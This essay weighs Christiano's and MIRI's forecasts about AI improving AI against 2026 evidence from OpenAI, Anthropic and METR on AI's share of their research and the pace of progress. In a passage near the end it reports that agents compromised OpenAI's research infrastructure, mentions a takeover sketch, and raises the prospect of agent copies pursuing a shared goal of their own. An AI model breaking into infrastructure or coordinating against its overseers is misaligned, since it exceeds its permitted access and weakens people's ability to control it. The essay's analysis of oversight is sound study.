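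Christiano read Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it made superhuman contributions in other fields. These proofs are such contributions, and they came when AI could beat experts at designing small experiments but, as far as anyone has measured, was still worse than people at deciding what AI research to do. The order of events so far fits Christiano's expectation better.

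The comparison is uneven, because the famous proofs are the best results from many attempts, while TasteVal averages a model's performance over six runs of every task. A list of the best ideas AI has contributed to machine learning might look more impressive, but companies have strong reasons to keep such ideas secret. The proofs are also consistent with some of what MIRI's writers believe. Soares thought that ordinary training could push an AI past a threshold in general ability before it was any good at improving itself, and such an AI might well master mathematics first.

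The evidence fits less well with Christiano's expectation that AI would overtake people at AI research and at other work at about the same time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI reports giving six models real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI can thus surpass experts at well-defined AI research problems while still falling short at the everyday work of a research organisation. Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of all human tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, but nobody has a list of those tasks to check this against.

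How easily an answer can be checked explains this pattern better than whether the task is AI research. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a program can score, which include much of mathematics and programming. Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the value of a direction may be unclear for years.

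Some AI research, such as making a training script faster, resembles a mathematics problem because the result is easy to measure, while other parts, such as choosing a direction for a research team, resemble management or investment. Each part seems to improve along with similar work in other fields, which supports Christiano's view that AI research doesn't depend on a special ability. AI may automate a large part of AI research well before it can do most jobs, because so many of the research steps have measurable results.

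That lead could grow. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading companies may not yet be training models directly to design good experiments. Their benchmark shows that at least part of this judgment can be scored, and companies could train on similar tasks. If they did, AI research would have the advantage over other fields that Christiano assumed it would lack.

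## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much AI does in their own research. Each company chose what to count and release, so the figures call for more caution than the results of a controlled trial. They are still the most direct evidence of how AI improves AI in practice, because benchmarks test AI on prepared problems.

### OpenAI's figures

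OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that in mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday people worked, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

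An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produced anything useful, so it is not equivalent to a day of human work. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as "researchers", and its figures omit some of the agents' use.

In the same account, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as an AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

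OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Every kind of work grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. But OpenAI was counting tokens, and a decision that commits a team for months may take only a few sentences, so planning would look small on this measure even if agents did a lot of it.

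Other records also indicate that agents took over much of the technical help. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team ended its office hours to work on other improvements. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's supply of chips had also grown a good deal.

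OpenAI followed this on 18 November with an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help were by then completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to OpenAI, the figure was 23% in March.

For a similar measurement in September, OpenAI had an AI system read the records of agents' sessions, decide whether the agent had succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours tasks with results that are easy to check. The AI system can also be wrong about whether the agent succeeded and about the time a person would need.

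If a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and an agent has a 46% chance of succeeding at each, independent of the others, it would finish all ten unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. If a researcher stepped in whenever the agent failed, it would still do nearly half the tasks alone. AI at this level can therefore save people a lot of time on long projects, even though it would almost never complete one without them.

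Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of checking explains much of the pattern in benchmarks, but it does not fully explain this gap, because engineers can measure the speed of inference code and check whether its output is correct. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system, where a change in one place can cause a fault in another. METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers found a similar weakness in AI's work on large, established projects.

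Christiano expected AI to take over some research tasks well before others. OpenAI's figures fit this and suggest that the order depends on fairly ordinary features of the work.

### Agent hours, code and progress

Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

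Agent hours measure an input to research, code is an intermediate output, and progress is the improvement in the resulting models. A slow human step can make the three grow at very different rates.

Suppose a researcher working without AI takes one idea from start to finish in a 40-hour week, spending 20 hours writing code, 10 running experiments, and 10 deciding what to try and judging the results. If agents take over the code and the experiments, the researcher can spend all 40 hours deciding and judging, which is enough for four ideas a week. The agents run for 124 hours a week, which matches OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, and write twice as much code per idea as the researcher did. But the company has enough chips to try only two ideas a week in a large model.

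| Per week | No agents | With agents | Twice as many agent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | 0 | 124 | 248 |
| Code, relative to before | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Ideas the researcher can judge | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ideas tried in a large model | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If every idea tried on a large model adds the same amount of progress, progress doubles while code grows eightfold. Doubling the agents' hours again produces more code but no more progress. More chips would help only until the company was trying four ideas a week, when the researcher's judgment would become the limit. After that, an AI that halved the time judging takes would help more than any number of extra coding agents.

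Anthropic expects that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will hold back the rest of its work.

Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to argue that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much, so they must be using code differently. Kwa suggests that people can now try many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Other METR staff dispute his model's assumptions.

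Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not advance Anthropic's AI research by four years.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI is superhuman at this task, but the task is one step in a long process, and people chose the goal and the measure of success.

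### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found large gains plausible.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, which METR thought gave little evidence either way. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse choice of answers and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's 2025 trial had already shown how badly developers judge their own speed-up.

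METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it can fully automate it. Christiano considered this stage the most important, and it would not show up in a survey limited to whether AI can replace a researcher.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's original case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the survey itself, internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

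The March poll had a larger sample, but it still asked people to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* dismisses such surveys as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any definition of a speed-up. One person might report how much code they produce, another how quickly they finish familiar tasks, and a third how much their research advances, so the average of their answers wouldn't measure any one of these.

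### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw internal benchmark scores and data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

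METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the progress of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main calculation.

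The interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy to be useful for comparing its best models, and nobody knows how closely the index follows ability at messier work.

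METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

The 80%, like the pace itself, is a judgment that outsiders can't check. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing. It acknowledged that much of what was removed had several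 plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

The redactions matter especially for the question of compute bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this on trust. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have helped test Christiano's hope that AI would speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research, since the outcome depends partly on how companies divide their computing power.

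### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress means a much larger speed-up for researchers.

Capabilities grow partly because companies use more training compute and partly because they find better algorithms. Suppose each had been adding one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps adding one unit, algorithms must add three to double the total, so algorithmic progress has to triple. With somewhat different assumptions the factor could be nearer two, so Cotra uses a range of two to three.

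Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally in the standard formula for research output. On that assumption, doubling the speed of research with the same compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Each researcher must therefore do the work of about four to nine researchers.

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a factor of ten, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at a factor of about twelve.

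The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it looks, because the staff's estimate has the faults METR had criticised in May. Cotra's figure also depends on how easily labour can replace compute for experiments. If labour and compute were strict complements, as in the earlier harmonic-mean example, adding labour alone could not make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, compute has probably not been a very tight limit at Anthropic so far.

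### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. For this second route, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

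In October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

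The day before, Anthropic had released an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the assessment covers a single model, while the later statement forecasts the course of the company's research. A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

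The threshold was also hard to locate in past data. In August Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

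People with access to the records couldn't agree to within a few months on when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. This disagreement would be strange if the threshold marked an abrupt change in how research works.

### One system or many, and who directs them

OpenAI's researchers often direct several agents at once, and those agents start others to help them. A growing share of researchers run four or more at the same time. This is much closer to automated research labour than to one AI redesigning itself. But many of the agents are copies of the same few models. If these copies came to pursue a shared goal of their own, people might have to deal with them as a single system, and they could not foresee this by counting agents.

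An episode at OpenAI gives some idea of how much the research depends on any one model. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra, then its strongest model, because early tests suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI did not report whether the research remained as productive.

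People still direct the work at both companies. OpenAI says people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger system and whether to release one. Over a recent six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

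Anthropic tested whether Claude could take over some of this direction. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice about how to continue an investigation, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic had deliberately selected human mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. It suggests that newer models are getting better at small research decisions, even if people still make the large ones.

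Whether humans direct the research also depends on whether they can control the AI. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which models trained, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI could still stop the work, but the agents had already done something nobody wanted. Yudkowsky's 2021 sketch of a takeover also began inside an ordinary company, with AI that people used as a research assistant. Christiano thought that stage would last for years, and a few months of records aren't enough to test his prediction.

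OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to publish an essay alongside the September account. He asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Gradual or sudden

Whether the acceleration at Anthropic looks gradual depends on which models one counts. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding models that Anthropic used only internally makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Progress that is continuous inside the company can look like a jump to the public, who see only some of the steps.

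OpenAI's agents likewise doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks over seven months, rather than going from helpless to independent with one model. On this point the records support Christiano. But the change has been fast enough to surprise specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would give people much less time to see it coming than many associate with gradual progress.

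### Sharing and secrecy

Christiano expected that companies could share the improvements AI finds, much as they share research now. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, other companies could use what Anthropic has learned, so the improvements are not specific to one system's design. On this point, Christiano's account fits better than the one he attributed to MIRI, in which an AI's changes to itself would be too strange to share.

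But companies that can share improvements may choose not to. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its methods secret. OpenAI has published counts of agents and tasks, and says it must balance openness against protecting proprietary information.

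Some of the gains spread anyway, because companies sell the models that do the work, and a competitor can use Claude to write its own training code. But buyers get the gains late, because both companies use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Secrecy and early access together could give one company a lasting lead even if no AI ever rewrites itself. If one company doubles its pace of improvement and another keeps the old pace, the gap between them grows each year by what used to be a year's progress.

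METR's data don't show that Anthropic is gaining such a lead. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. OpenAI's figures also suggest that at least one competitor is getting more help from AI.

### What AI earns elsewhere

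Christiano forecast that once AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more to the rest of the economy, with a median of about $1 trillion. AI may have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks, but it is less clear that it has done so across the industry.

Revenue is a rough check. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expects it has picked up again.

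If these companies began 2026 with revenue of about $30 billion a year, roughly the total that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, eightfold growth would bring them to $240 billion by the end of the year, and fivefold growth to $150 billion. To reach $1 trillion at the eightfold rate, they would have had to start from $125 billion. So by revenue, AI is probably near the bottom of Christiano's range and well below his median.

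However, Christiano forecast value, and revenue is what customers pay. A firm might pay $1,000 for work that is worth $4,000 to it. At that ratio, $240 billion in revenue would correspond to almost $1 trillion in value. Nobody has measured the real ratio. Todd expects prices to be below value, if anything, because competition from freely available models holds them down. The revenue total also omits Gemini and the use of free models. On the other hand, it includes sales to other AI developers, which Christiano's forecast left out, and some customers may be paying for tools that turn out to be worth less than they hoped.

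Even the low estimate fits poorly with an AI that learns to improve AI while remaining nearly useless for anything else. It is weaker evidence of how many kinds of work AI can do, because if most of the money comes from people who write software, AI could be earning hundreds of billions of dollars from work that closely resembles AI research.
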